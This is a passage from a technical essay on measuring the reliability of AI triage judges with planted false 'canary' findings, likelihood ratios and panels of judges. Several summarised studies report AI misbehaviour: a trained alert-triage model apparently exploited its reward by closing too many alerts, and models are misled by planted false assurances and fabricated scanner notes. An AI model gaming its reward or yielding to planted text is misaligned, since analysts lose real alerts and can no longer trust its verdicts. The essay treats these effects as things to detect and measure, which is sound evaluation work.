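A model can also check its own work. In *Using LLMs to Adjudicate Static-Analysis Alerts with Error Reduction Techniques*, Klieber, Svoboda and colleagues (2026) ran a model several times on each alert and checked whether the verdicts agreed. The model then read the reasoning from each run and chose a verdict.

The tests used three collections of test programs and three mid-tier models (o4-mini, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b). With these checks, the models confirmed at most 5.2% of false alerts and rejected at most 2% of real bugs in each collection. A real bug counted as caught if the system flagged it for repair or for a person's attention.

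AWS argues that extra passes would not solve Deception Benchmark, because repetition catches errors that vary from run to run but not a mistake the model makes every time. This is compatible with the result from Klieber and colleagues, who did not select cases for being likely to fool models.

The model was also asked to write a program that would trigger the reported flaw. A validity check rejected every program written for a false alarm, so a program that passed was strong evidence of a real bug. The maintainer could use this method to recheck canaries that the model confirmed.

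### What strictness costs

Reports of successful filtering often emphasize the share of false alarms removed. At the Chinese company Tencent, for example, the best techniques removed 94% to 98% of them, according to *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (2026). That figure doesn't show how many real bugs a filter discards.

A November 2026 study of intrusion alerts measured both. Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, simulated the computer systems of a large company and gave two Gemini models the alerts from its detection software. The models could close an alert or leave it for a human analyst:

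| Model | False alarms left open | Attack alerts closed | Attacks lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 flash-lite | 4 of 49 (8%) | 31 of 59 (53%) | 17 of 39 |
| Gemini 3.1 flash-lite, with limits | 11 of 49 (22%) | 17 of 59 (29%) | 11 of 39 |
| Gemini 4 | 5 of 49 (10%) | 21 of 59 (36%) | 12 of 39 |

An attack counts as lost when none of its alerts remain open. Without limits on closing alerts, the two models lost 44% and 31% of the attacks. The limits allowed the model to close an alert only if it was at least 90% confident and the detection software had not rated the risk as very high. They kept six attacks from being lost but left seven more false alarms open.

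Training can make a triage model even more willing to dismiss alerts. Canale trained a small model with a reward of 1 for closing a false alarm and 0 for sending it to a person. Closing an attack earned −1, and sending it to a person earned 0.5. If an alert has a probability *p* of being an attack, closing it therefore pays more when:

(1 − *p*) − *p* > 0.5 × *p*, or *p* < 0.4

Before this training, the model closed 36% of alerts about types of attack it had not seen. Afterwards it closed between 43% and 86%, depending on the run, across six runs. Canale suggests that the model learned to exploit the reward, but could not test this directly. A company that trains a model to reject canaries could create a similar incentive.

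More rounds of review can also discard real findings. In *HoF-Bench*, Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues (2026) tested whether ten models could rediscover 95 known vulnerabilities. Each reported finding went through three rounds of triage, followed by a final decision. From the stored verdicts, they identified 645 findings that would have survived with fewer rounds. Of these, 70 (11%) matched a known vulnerability and another 28 partly matched one.

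The later rounds were still slightly useful overall. A single round would have kept 974 rediscoveries, while the full process kept 1,007 because it also restored findings that the first round had rejected. These totals count each vulnerability once for every model and set-up that found it, and an automated judge decided which findings counted as rediscoveries. The other findings are unverified rather than known to be false, so HoF-Bench can't measure false confirmation. Its makers work for AISLE, which sells AI tools for finding vulnerabilities.

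### How the wording of the task changes the verdict

The way the maintainer describes a finding can push a model in either direction. Mitropoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Exploiting Confirmation Bias in LLM-Assisted Security Code Review*, gave four older models 247 vulnerable files and 250 patched ones. The prompts were neutral, suggested or asserted that the code had a bug, or suggested or asserted that it didn't. The table compares the neutral prompt with the two strongest versions:

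| Model | Patched files flagged, neutral | Patched files flagged, "has a bug" | Vulnerable files missed, neutral | Vulnerable files missed, "bug-free" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 97% | 98% | 3% | 96% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68% | 82% | 32% | 91% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 93% | 96% | 4% | 21% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 95% | 98% | 3% | 46% |

Assurances that the code was safe had much larger effects than warnings, partly because a model that already flags 97% of patched files can hardly flag more. Claude 3.5 Haiku, which started at 68%, flagged more files when told there was a bug, but only 43% when given just a hint of one. These models are old, so the exact sizes of the effects may not apply to current ones.

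Newer models also accept false assurances more readily than false alarms. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) came closest to planting canaries when they attached fabricated scanner notes to C and C++ functions. They wrote in some notes that a repaired function still lacked a safety check, and in others that a vulnerable function already had one. Reading the function was enough to refute either kind.

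The fabricated alarms mostly made models less likely to call repaired functions vulnerable. DeepSeek's non-reasoning model called 33% of these functions vulnerable when it saw true notes about the same operations, but only 21% when it saw a false alarm. With false alarms, none of the eleven model configurations became significantly less accurate. The fabricated assurances reduced detection of real vulnerabilities by 19 percentage points for GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. Liu and Gao suggest that an alarm prompts the model to look for the missing check, whereas an assurance leads it to stop looking.

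A canary that names a missing check may therefore be unusually easy to reject, because it shows the model where to look for contrary evidence. In a separate test, where the DeepSeek model checked each note on its own, the refutation rate again varied with the method of fabrication. The model refuted 93% of the false alarms copied from the vulnerable version of a function, but only 70% of those claiming that an existing check at an arbitrary place was missing.

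Across all the false alarms in that test, the model confirmed 6% and left 15% unclear. It also refuted 45% of the true concerns.

### What labelled test sets and canaries can each measure

The maintainer can use a labelled test set to compare models before she trusts one with her reports. Deception Benchmark has thousands of safe samples, enough to estimate a false-confirmation rate to within about 1.5 percentage points. By contrast, if a model confirms 4 of 20 canaries, the 95% interval for that rate runs from 8% to 42%. Large sets also contain enough real flaws of each type to reveal weaknesses that a handful of positive controls might miss, such as Claude Sonnet 4's trouble with weak hashing.

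Most of these sets are public, so a model may have seen the answers in training. Klieber and colleagues removed identifying details from Juliet programs, but found that o4-mini could often still work out the programs' original identity. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) points out that names such as "good" and "bad" in Juliet may also give away the labels. When Xiong and Zhang gave models only the file names from the OWASP Benchmark, the models did no better than chance, which is reassuring but doesn't rule out subtler kinds of memory. AWS publishes its samples without the labels. A model is also less likely to have seen the answers if a maintainer writes new canaries and keeps the answer key private.

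Precision also depends on the share of real findings in the test set. *Beyond Benchmarks* describes an earlier system that was evaluated partly on 749 warnings, only 13 of which needed action. The system caught all 13, but a system that misses a fifth of real problems would still catch all 13 about one time in 18. About 84% of the warnings in its Juliet test needed action, which made high precision easy to achieve. The maintainer would learn little about her own batch from the precision on either test. With the direct prompt, Claude Opus 5's precision on Deception Benchmark is about 70%, but the same error rates would give a precision of 29% on a batch where 15% of findings are true.

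Canaries test the triage system in use, including its code, prompt, tools and filters. A benchmark run separately would miss a faulty filter that confirms reports before the model sees them. Canaries can also reveal a change, such as a reworded prompt or a new version of the model, on the day it happens.

The maintainer might use a labelled set to choose a model and a prompt, then write canaries that imitate the mistakes she found, such as ignoring a network rule. If the canary confirmation rate later jumps, she can rerun the labelled set with the original prompt and settings. A worse score would suggest that the model has changed. If the score is unchanged, the cause is more likely to be her prompt, filters or new canaries.

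## Working systems that plant known-bad items

Few published systems plant known-bad items in live work. The Kitchen Loop is the closest of them to the canary method. In this framework, language-model agents use software, report what breaks, and write and merge the repairs. Roy (2026), in *The Kitchen Loop*, describes running it on two products of the company Almanak. One of them, Edge, watches cryptocurrency markets and publishes signals, such as a warning about a theft or a report of an unusually high yield. Each signal counts as a finding.

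Edge passes every signal through a four-layer quality gate. The first layer checks the format, the second compares the figures with live data services, and the third looks for duplicates and old timestamps. The fourth is a panel of three language models (GPT, Claude and Gemini) that judges the reasoning. Most of the gate is therefore ordinary code, so Edge is an imperfect example of model triage. But its bad signals are planted among the real ones, as canaries would be.

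Roy sorts them into four tiers by how deceptive they are:

| Tier | Canaries | Example | Caught in iteration 1 | Caught in iteration 163 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Obviously bad | 6 | A yield of 999,999% | 100% | 100% |
| 2. Shadow | 5 | A real event that is already over | 33% | 100% |
| 3. Adversarial | 5 | Accurate data with a wrong conclusion | 67% | 100% |
| 4. Mixed | 5 | Three true claims and two invented ones in one signal | Added around iteration 100 | 100% |

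Edge completed 163 iterations (cycles of the loop) in two and a half weeks. Three more tests simulate data service failures, such as a timeout, to check that the gate marks a signal as unverifiable instead of letting it pass.

The gate rejected every Tier 1 canary. Some had a blank title or no identifier, which any format check would reject, so this tier mainly shows that the gate is still running. That is useful to know when agents merge 366 changes to the code in under three weeks.

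Tier 2 was much harder. Its signals are factually true but old, trivial or from a poor source, and they falsely imply that a reader should act on them now. The catch rate stayed at 33%, a canary confirmation rate of 67%, for more than 70 iterations. Attempts to raise it with the panel of models produced no upward trend, with between zero and two canaries caught per iteration. After fixed rules such as STALE_NARRATIVES and STALE_CATALYSTS were added to the loop, the catch rate rose to 100% and stayed there to the end.

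Roy concludes that fixed checks outperform model judgment where safety is critical. The comparison is not quite fair to the models, because it is unclear whether they could look up current data, and a signal's text alone doesn't show that an event has ended. The rules also had an advantage because they encoded failures that had already occurred in the loop.

### Rules fitted to the canaries

Suppose a stale canary reports a token giveaway that ended in March. A rule that blocks any signal naming that giveaway will catch the canary every time but miss a signal about a different giveaway that ended in April. A rule that compares the closing date with today's date will catch both. Either rule scores 100% on the original canary. The names of Edge's rules suggest lists of outdated stories, but they are weak evidence of how the rules work.

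An operator needs fresh canaries to distinguish the two kinds of rule. The operator should freeze the rules and ask someone who has not read them to write, say, 20 new stale signals. If the gate catches 19, the rules work on more than the examples that inspired them. If it catches 9, the earlier 100% applied only to the old canaries. The 20 signals are no longer fresh once anyone uses the misses to write another rule.

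Even if the canaries had all been new, they would have been weak evidence because there were so few. A gate that lets through 45% of stale signals would still catch five out of five about one time in twenty. Six Tier 1 canaries over 163 iterations make 978 tests without an escape, which would put the escape rate below about 0.3% if the tests were independent. But Roy's list suggests that the loop replayed the same six signals, in which case the tests show that the gate is stable but cover only six examples of a bad signal.

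The starting percentages of 33% and 67% are also puzzling, because a single run with five canaries can only produce multiples of 20%. They would fit one and two out of three, so the tiers may have been smaller at first, or the percentages may be averages over several runs. With three canaries, the 95% interval around 33% runs from 6% to 79%, and the rise from 67% to 100% in Tier 3 could be due to one canary.

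Other details don't agree either. Roy gives a total of 24 canaries plus the three data-service tests, but the four tiers add up to 21. He dates the Tier 2 repair to iteration 124 in some places and between iterations 13 and 87 in another. He credits the fixed rules in the main text but extra fact-checkers in an appendix. The Kitchen Loop is good evidence that planting canaries in a live system is practical, but these inconsistencies make it a poor guide to why the catch rate rose.

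Roy had expected the gate to catch 50 to 80% of Tier 2, 30 to 60% of Tier 3 and 20 to 50% of Tier 4. Once a gate catches every canary, the canaries can reveal a breakdown but no further improvement. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) recommends planting test cases that no agent can pass honestly, so that a score of 100% triggers a search for leaked answers. It also keeps a frozen set of cases out of tuning, to detect a system that has learned to satisfy its evaluator.

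By iteration 163, every ordinary signal was passing the first three layers of Edge's gate. Either all the signals were sound, or some had errors unlike those in the canaries. It is impossible to tell which from the pass rate, because the rate comes from the gate.

If a Tier 1 canary escaped, the loop was designed to warn its operator and continue. Escapes in the other tiers triggered no warning. By contrast, the loop automatically stopped taking on new work when more than ten code changes were waiting to be merged. No Tier 1 canary escaped in the 163 iterations, so the warning was never triggered.

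### Altered numbers as decoys

Someone has to write each of Edge's canaries, but a program can produce false numbers by the thousand. Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, used this to test a checker for papers written by AI agents. The papers came from a public benchmark in which nine agents each attempted fifteen research problems and left behind all their files. The checker, which is ordinary code and contains no language model, tries to trace every number in a paper to the experiment that produced it:

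1. It searches the agent's result files for a value that rounds to the number in the paper.
2. It scores how well the words around that value match the words around the number. For example, an entropy of 0.8749 in one paper matched an entry labelled "half_chain_entropy_bits".
3. It repeats the search with up to ten altered values. For 0.4583, these run from 0.4573 to 0.4593.
4. It certifies the number only if the score reaches a fixed threshold and beats the score of every altered value.

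One more altered value, 0.4590 in this example, is not used in those steps. The checker treats it as if the paper had reported it. The value is wrong by construction, so certifying it is an error. The share of such values that the checker certifies estimates its false certification rate without any labeling. Across 1,351 claims, that share was 1.3%.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues also labelled 211 reported results by hand, which makes it possible to check the estimate. The results files supported 158 of them and did not support the other 53. Here is how four versions of the checker did:

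| Rule for certifying a number | Altered values certified | Unsupported numbers certified | Supported numbers certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| The value appears anywhere in the files | 87.4% | 50 of 53 | 158 of 158 |
| The context score reaches the threshold | 18.9% | 8 of 53 | 95 of 158 |
| The score beats every altered value | 3.8% | 16 of 53 | 104 of 158 |
| Both conditions on the score | 1.3% | 7 of 53 | 78 of 158 |

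The full checker certified 13% of the unsupported numbers, ten times the rate for altered values. Part of this gap arises because the sample deliberately over-represented numbers that the checker had certified. Weighted figures for the held-out papers allow a rough correction. About 31% of all results in those papers were unsupported. The checker certified 23% of all results, and 5% of those certifications were wrong. That gives a false-confirmation rate of 0.23 × 0.05 ÷ 0.31, or about 4%. This is three times the rate for altered values, but the sample is too small to rule out that the two rates are equal.

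Comparing the table's rows gives clearer evidence, because they all use the same 211 results. Adding the comparison with altered values to the context score cut the decoy rate from 18.9% to 1.3%, but removed only one of the eight real errors. Choosing between the second and third rules by decoy rate would favor the third, even though it certified twice as many unsupported numbers as the second.

The decoys look exactly like real numbers, but they are not exchangeable with the agents' errors, because the agents rarely invented numbers. In 47 of the 53 cases, the value was in the files but belonged to something else, such as a different experiment or a standard deviation that the paper presented as a mean. Most altered values also appear somewhere in the files, but only by coincidence, and the comparison in step 4 screens out most coincidences. The extra altered value also closely resembles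 the ten that the checker uses to set its standard, so a low acceptance rate is partly built in. A genuine value taken from the wrong experiment in the same files would be more like the agents' errors.

No language model judged the altered values, but Alfaqeeh and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5.5 the hand-labelled numbers and the evidence the human labellers had seen. It recognised 95% of the supported numbers and accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported ones, or 36%. All 19 came from the wrong source. It accepted none of the six unsupported numbers that had no source. Canaries with invented numbers might therefore have made the model look far more reliable than it was, though six are too few to be sure.

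### A panel that refuses nine candidates in ten

Other systems try to establish reliability without planting anything. In August 2026, Fox, Markham and colleagues audited three commercial AI scribes, programs that draft a doctor's notes from a consultation (*One note in three*, 2026). They ran 142 consultations through the scribes and had Claude Opus 5 search the 565 notes for errors. It proposed 13,678 errors and rated 5,898 of them important enough to review. Two models, Claude Opus 5 again and GPT-5.5, then tried to refute each of these, and a third model settled disagreements. The models had instructions to reject any finding they could defensibly reject. Of the 5,898 findings, 618 (10.5%) survived.

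A panel that refuses nine candidates in ten may seem unlikely to confirm a false one. But the share it confirms depends on prevalence and sensitivity as well as on the false-confirmation rate. Consider two imaginary panels:

| | Panel A | Panel B |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates that are true | 12% | 50% |
| True candidates confirmed | 80% | 11% |
| False candidates confirmed | 1% | 10% |
| All candidates confirmed | 10.5% | 10.5% |
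| Precision | 92% | 52% |

Panel A and Panel B reject the same share of candidates, but Panel A is very good at recognising real errors, while Panel B is barely better than chance.

The refusal rate also depends heavily on the instruction. Claude Opus 5 confirmed 9.3% of a sample of 1,295 candidates under the strict instruction. Fox and colleagues then gave it the same candidates and evidence, but asked it to keep anything that a reasonable reviewer would want corrected, and it confirmed 79.0%. The difference therefore comes almost entirely from the standard.

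Many of the refused candidates weren't false. GPT-5.5 reviewed 40 of the refused claims that a note had left something out. It judged 65% of them unimportant or unnecessary in that kind of note, and in another 25% it found the missing fact elsewhere in the note. The transcript lacked the fact in only one of the 40. GPT-5.5 was also on the panel, so this is not an independent check. If its review is roughly right, the panel rejected these candidates mostly for reasons other than fabrication, and the panel's record is weak evidence of how it would handle an invented error.

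Two clinicians checked a small part of the work by hand. One, a physician on the research team, upheld 20 of 21 confirmed findings, and the other, who was independent, upheld 12 of 12, which is direct evidence of high precision. But they also reviewed 13 candidates that the panel had refused, without knowing which those were, and judged all of them genuine, so they accepted 45 of the 46 items they saw.

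Fox and colleagues acknowledge that this pattern could mean either that nearly all the items were real or that clinicians tend to accept whatever someone asks them to check. Canaries could distinguish between these explanations because, unlike the refused candidates, they are known to be false. A suitable canary would claim that a note omits the patient's penicillin allergy when the note plainly records it. It could go to both the panel and the clinicians.

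The researchers wrote 30 of the consultations themselves and planted details in them that scribes tend to mishandle. These details test the scribe that writes the note, whereas a canary would test whoever reviews it.

### Agreement with past decisions

The software company Elastic took a different approach when AI made bug reports easy to write. According to Elastic's *Agents vs. agents*, the company's bounty programme received more than 1,390 reports in the first half of 2026, more than in the previous two years combined. In its triage system, Claude analyses each report in eight stages. A separate review step then assesses the report before reading Claude's analysis, and if the finding looks plausible, the system tries to reproduce it on a temporary machine. A person makes the final decision.

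Elastic tested the system on 764 old reports with known outcomes, and the system agreed with the human analysts on 85% of them. This overall accuracy figure does not separate wrongful confirmations from wrongful rejections.

The company published two figures for a smaller sample of 300 reports, an accuracy of 84% and a precision of 68%. Even together they leave the false-confirmation rate open, because it depends on how many of the reports were real:

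| | If 20% were real | If 30% were real |
|---|---|---|
| Real reports accepted | 38% | 88% |
| False reports accepted | 4% | 18% |

Both columns give an accuracy of 84% and a precision of 68%. In the first column, the system misses most real vulnerabilities, and in the second it confirms almost one in five false reports. Publishing the four counts behind the percentages would remove the ambiguity.

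Fitting to the sample is also better documented here than in Edge's case. Elastic's engineers ran the system on the 300 reports, studied every mistake, added rules and ran it again. After five rounds, accuracy had risen from 75% to 84% and precision from 52% to 68%. When they ran it on all 3,300 or so past reports, they found failures that had not shown up in the sample. The system confirmed too many false reports of injection flaws, and it had become too quick to reject reports of cross-site scripting, in which an attacker's code runs in another visitor's browser.

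The engineers used the full history to write more rules and took examples from it for the system's instructions. The 764 test reports seem to come from the same history. If they do, the 85% was partly measured on material that shaped the system, and the system could score lower on new reports.

New reports may also differ because many are now AI-written and HackerOne filters them with its own AI before they reach Elastic's system. The outcomes in the test are also past human decisions, some of which may be wrong. Elastic calls performance on new reports "the number that matters" and is still collecting it. An early hint comes from the reproduction stage, where about half of the attempts confirm the finding. Some failures involve old software versions, and in others the reported behaviour turns out to be normal.

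A past score also stops being reliable when the system changes. *Auditing and Repairing LLM-as-Judge Failures in a Production Text-to-SQL Pipeline* (2026) describes a team that uses model judges to check database queries and began its audit only after analysts complained. The team now tests each judge on a fresh labelled set whenever the model version or database structure changes. It found that a judge's rate of wrongful objections on one database does not carry over to another.

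Canaries would give Elastic a current estimate at little computing cost. At $0.50 to $1.15 per analysis, 40 of them would cost $20 to $46, plus a few dollars for each one that reached the reproduction stage. Writing them would take more care than usual because the system requires more evidence for types of report that the company has rarely accepted. If most of the canaries were of those types, the measured confirmation rate would be too low. They should therefore have the same mix of types as the false reports Elastic now receives.

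## How verdicts are discounted after canaries are confirmed

When a model confirms canaries, the maintainer has to remove them from the results and then decide how far to trust the model's verdicts on the real findings. She gives canaries and positive controls zero weight in the tally of findings because she already knows the answers. In the illustration with 200 candidates, the model confirmed 104 items, made up of 80 candidates, 6 of 40 canaries and 18 of 20 positive controls. Only the 80 candidates belong in the tally. She also removes the 34 canaries that the model rejected, because counting them would overstate the number of false findings in the batch.

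Down-weighting means trusting a judge's other verdicts less after it confirms canaries. The maintainer can void the batch, lower the probability she attaches to each confirmed finding, or give one judge's verdicts less weight than another's. No published experiment appears to have tested whether weights based on canaries improve triage. The formulas below follow from probability theory, and the measurements come from judges tested on other items with known answers. Every method that uses canaries assumes exchangeability, so if the canaries are too easy to reject, the discount will be too small.

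### Voiding a batch

The crudest discount is a threshold. Suppose the maintainer decides in advance to void any batch in which the model confirms 8 or more of 40 canaries. A model that confirms 10% of canaries in the long run would reach this threshold in about 4% of batches. At a long-run rate of 20%, it would do so in 56% of batches, and at 30%, in 94%. The 6 confirmed canaries in the illustration fall below the threshold.

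The right threshold depends on how rare true findings are. For a target precision:

highest acceptable false-confirmation rate = sensitivity × prevalence ÷ (1 − prevalence) × (1 − target) ÷ target

With 90% sensitivity and a third of the candidates true, precision stays above 50% until the false-confirmation rate reaches 45%. If only 15% of the candidates are true, as in the SQLite example, precision falls to 50% when the rate reaches 16%.

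Asking the same model again is a poor way to re-check a voided batch. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, sampled the same judge several times on each item and took the majority verdict. Their smallest model was right 46.3% of the time with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five. Errors in repeated votes correlated at 0.94 to 0.97 for one family of models and 0.66 to 0.71 for another, where 1 would mean the votes always go wrong together.

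Re-running a batch until it passes is worse, because repeated attempts make it more likely to pass by luck. A model that confirms 20% of canaries has a 44% chance of passing the rule above in one attempt, and an 82% chance of passing at least once in three attempts with fresh canaries each time.

Running code is a better check than asking a model for a verdict. Dolan-Gavitt (2025), in *AI Agents for Offsec with Zero False Positives*, reported very high false-positive rates when his team simply asked a language model whether a vulnerability was real. The team instead asked the model for evidence and validated it with non-AI code. He thought this might change as models improved.

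### The likelihood ratio

A likelihood ratio is a finer discount than a threshold. It compares how often the model gives a verdict on true findings with how often it gives the same verdict on false ones:

odds after a confirmation = odds before × sensitivity ÷ false-confirmation rate

odds after a rejection = odds before × (1 − sensitivity) ÷ (1 − false-confirmation rate)

The prevalence correction put the share of true candidates at one third, which is odds of 1 to 2. The positive controls give a sensitivity of 90% and the canaries a false-confirmation rate of 15%, so the ratio for a confirmation is 0.90/0.15 = 6, and the odds become 3 to 1. The table shows what would happen with worse canary results if the odds beforehand stayed at 1 to 2:

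| False-confirmation rate | Ratio for a confirmation | Odds after a confirmation | Chance that a confirmed finding is true | Chance that a rejected finding is true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 6 | 3 to 1 | 75% | 6% |
| 45% | 2 | 1 to 1 | 50% | 8% |
| 90% | 1 | 1 to 2 | 33% | 33% |

In the last row, a verdict does not change the odds. In the middle row, the model's confirmations are right about half the time, but its rejections are still fairly reliable, so a maintainer who voids such a batch could re-check only the confirmed findings.

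If a triager applies one discount to a whole batch, all 80 confirmed findings get the same 75% chance of being real. Their order does not change, and she cannot tell which 20 or so are false. The discount can still change what she does next. At 90%, she might send every confirmed finding straight to a developer, while at 50% she would probably want someone to reproduce each bug first.

The ratio becomes more useful when the findings differ in other ways. Suppose that half of the reports from established contributors are true, but only one in ten from new accounts. With a ratio of 6, a confirmed report is 86% likely to be true if it comes from an established contributor and 40% likely if from a new account. This assumes that the model has the same error rates on both groups.

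The maintainer can also calculate a separate ratio for each kind of finding. If the model confirms 1 of 20 canaries about memory errors and 5 of 20 about missing permission checks, and its sensitivity is 90% for both, the ratios are 18 and 3.6. From odds of 1 to 2, a confirmed memory error is then 90% likely to be real and a confirmed permission flaw 64% likely. But one more confirmed canary about a memory error would halve the ratio of 18 to 9. The kind also has to be identifiable before anyone knows whether the finding is real. "Cites an invented function" does not qualify, because showing that the function is invented already refutes the finding.

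*Who Judges the Judge?* (2025) trains separate models to predict how reliable each judge will be on a particular text, picks the judges with the highest predictions, and weights them in proportion to those predictions. A few dozen canaries would probably be far too few to train such models.

### Shrinkage when canaries are few

If the model confirms none of the canaries, the false-confirmation rate is zero and the likelihood ratio is infinite, so every confirmed finding would count as certain. That would be absurd after five canaries. Li (2026), in *Calibrate, Don't Curate*, avoids the problem by adding one right and one wrong answer to each judge's record:

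weight = log((right answers + 1) ÷ (wrong answers + 1))

A judge that was right on 3 of 3 items gets log 4, one that was right on 30 of 30 gets log 31, and an untested one gets log 1, which is zero. This pull towards zero is called shrinkage.

Li's formula uses a single record for each judge. For triage, the maintainer can treat canaries and positive controls separately in the same way:

likelihood ratio = (controls confirmed + 1) ÷ (controls planted + 2) ÷ [(canaries confirmed + 1) ÷ (canaries planted + 2)]

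With 18 of 20 positive controls confirmed, this gives:

| Canaries confirmed | Ratio without shrinkage | Ratio with shrinkage |
|---|---|---|
| None planted | Unknown | 1.7 |
| 0 of 5 | Infinite | 6.0 |
| 0 of 40 | Infinite | 36 |
| 6 of 40 | 6 | 5.2 |

Verdicts from a model that makes no errors on 5 canaries are therefore discounted about as much as verdicts from one that makes 6 errors on 40. In the illustration, shrinkage lowers the chance that a confirmed finding is true from 75% to 72%.

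Li's experiments come closest to testing canary-based weights. They used four public benchmarks in which judges compare two answers and the better one is known. Li used a labelled half of each benchmark to set the weights and the other half to test them. The experiments compared keeping only the most accurate judges with keeping all of them at different weights, and in both cases Li used the labelled half to adjust the resulting probabilities. On all four benchmarks, the full panel gave better probabilities than the top five judges, whose error was 19% to 123% higher on a standard measure.

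This favours discounting a weak judge over dropping it. However, the panels had 38 to 174 judges and at least 175 labelled items for setting the weights, and none of the items were planted false findings. Without the adjustment on labelled data, dropping weak judges sometimes worked better.

### Weights for several judges

When several judges triage the same batch, the maintainer can multiply their likelihood ratios, or add the logarithms, which comes to the same thing. Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, derive the weights for judges that make different errors on true and false items. In the terms of triage they are:

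weight of a confirmation = log(sensitivity ÷ false-confirmation rate)

weight of a rejection = log((1 − sensitivity) ÷ (1 − false-confirmation rate))

Here are three imaginary judges:

| Judge | Sensitivity | False-confirmation rate | Ratio for a confirmation | Ratio for a rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 15% | 6 | 0.12 |
| B | 80% | 40% | 2 | 0.33 |
| C | 60% | 5% | 12 | 0.42 |

If A and C confirm a finding and B rejects it, the combined ratio is 24, and odds of 1 to 2 become 12 to 1, a 92% probability that the finding is true. If B and C confirm it and A rejects it, the combined ratio is about 2.8, and the probability is only 59%. A majority vote would treat the two findings alike because each has two confirmations and one rejection.

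The Dawid–Skene model, which dates from 1979, estimates each judge's error rates from the verdicts alone. As *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) explains, it also estimates how common each answer is, and it assumes that the judges err independently once the true answer is fixed. A common way to fit it goes like this:

1. Take the majority verdict on each finding as a first guess.
2. Calculate each judge's sensitivity and false-confirmation rate as if the guesses were right.
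3. Use those rates to recalculate the probability that each finding is true.
4. Repeat the last two steps until the numbers settle.

If most of the judges make the same mistake, the first guess is wrong and the later rounds may never correct it. Planted items can help because the maintainer can fix the probability at zero for canaries and at one for positive controls in every round. She should still leave the planted items out when she estimates prevalence.

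### The judge that rejects everything

If the maintainer based her weights on canaries alone, a judge that rejects everything would get the largest weight on the panel, even though its verdicts are worthless.

Adding positive controls does not solve the problem if the analysis then reduces each judge's results to overall accuracy. *A Jury, Not an Electorate* (2026) applies an established rule that weights each judge by a single reliability figure. For yes-or-no verdicts, the weight is log(accuracy ÷ (1 − accuracy)). A judge that rejects all 60 planted items (40 canaries and 20 positive controls) has an accuracy of 67%, so each of its rejections would halve the odds that a finding is true. If the analysis instead uses separate rejection rates for canaries and positive controls, both rates are 1, so their ratio is 1 and the judge's rejections leave the odds unchanged.

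Less extreme cases occur in practice. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reports that AceMath-7B-RM, a model that scores answers to mathematics problems, accepted only 2.0% of answers that had been deliberately corrupted to make them wrong, but rejected 39.2% of correct ones. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 30 for an acceptance and 0.4 for a rejection. If the prior odds that an answer is right are 1 to 2, an accepted answer is 94% likely to be right and a rejected answer is 17% likely to be right. A weight based only on the 2.0% would treat both verdicts as excellent evidence.

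The Youden index condenses the two rates into one number, sensitivity minus false-confirmation rate. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge that confirms everything or rejects everything. *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models* (2026) uses it to compare checkers that look for faults in mathematical models of planning problems. Some of these models contained deliberately inserted faults. If the finding is "this model has a fault", three of the judges did as follows:

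| Judge | Sensitivity | False-confirmation rate | Youden index | Ratio for a confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen judge | 87.1% | 53.3% | 0.34 | 1.6 |
| R1-distill judge | 43.2% | 1.7% | 0.42 | 25 |
| DeepSeek-V4-flash | 91.7% | 20.0% | 0.72 | 4.6 |

The index favours DeepSeek-V4-flash, but a fault reported by R1-distill is more likely to be real. Which judge is better depends on whether the maintainer wants to miss few faults or to act on a report without checking it. The ratio of 25 is also very uncertain, because a single false alarm in 60 would produce a rate of 1.7%.

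### Judges that share errors

If three judges, each with a likelihood ratio of 6, all confirm a finding, multiplying their ratios gives 216, which raises odds of 1 to 2 to 108 to 1. This is right only if the judges' errors are independent. If they always make the same errors, the second and third verdicts add nothing, and the odds stay at 3 to 1, where the first verdict put them.

Language models are much closer to the second situation. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge 1,000 items from each of three datasets. On the main dataset, the models classified whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and the correct label was the majority view of 100 people. Kohli calculated the effective number of judges with the same formula that gives the effective number of similar canaries.

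The average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. All nine agreed on 319 items and were wrong on 9.1% of them. If they had erred independently, the figure would have been about 0.02%. Some of the shared errors may come from ambiguous sentences, but a benchmark with clear right answers gave a similar result, 2.0 independent votes.

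Weighting the judges' votes did little to improve accuracy. On the main dataset, a simple majority was right 72.0% of the time, a vote weighted by each judge's known accuracy 72.2%, and Dawid–Skene 70.7%. Independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94%. Across all four datasets, the weighted vote and Dawid–Skene closed at most 11% of the gap between a simple majority and independent judges.

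Kohli's finding that the best single judge matched or beat the whole panel and Li's advice to keep weak judges can both hold, because Kohli counted correct verdicts while Li scored probabilities after adjusting them on labelled data. A weak judge's dissent can show that an item is uncertain without changing the verdict.

Balasubramanian and colleagues prove that a method that assumes the judges are independent can keep making errors no matter how many judges are added. In their three-judge example, such a method is nearly certain to pick the wrong answer, even with each judge's exact error rates. Their alternative adds a term for each pair of judges to account for how often the two agree beyond what their error rates explain. It outperformed the usual methods on three real datasets, with six language models as judges. Six judges make 15 pairs, though, and 40 canaries would be little data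 for estimating that many terms.

For a small panel, the maintainer can treat a unanimous verdict as a single verdict. Suppose that all three judges confirm the same 4 of the 40 canaries and the same 16 of the 20 positive controls. The ratio for a unanimous confirmation is then 0.80/0.10 = 8, far below 216, and the finding is 80% likely to be true. This calculation doesn't assume that the judges are independent, but nobody seems to have tested it on canaries.

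### Minority veto and regression correction

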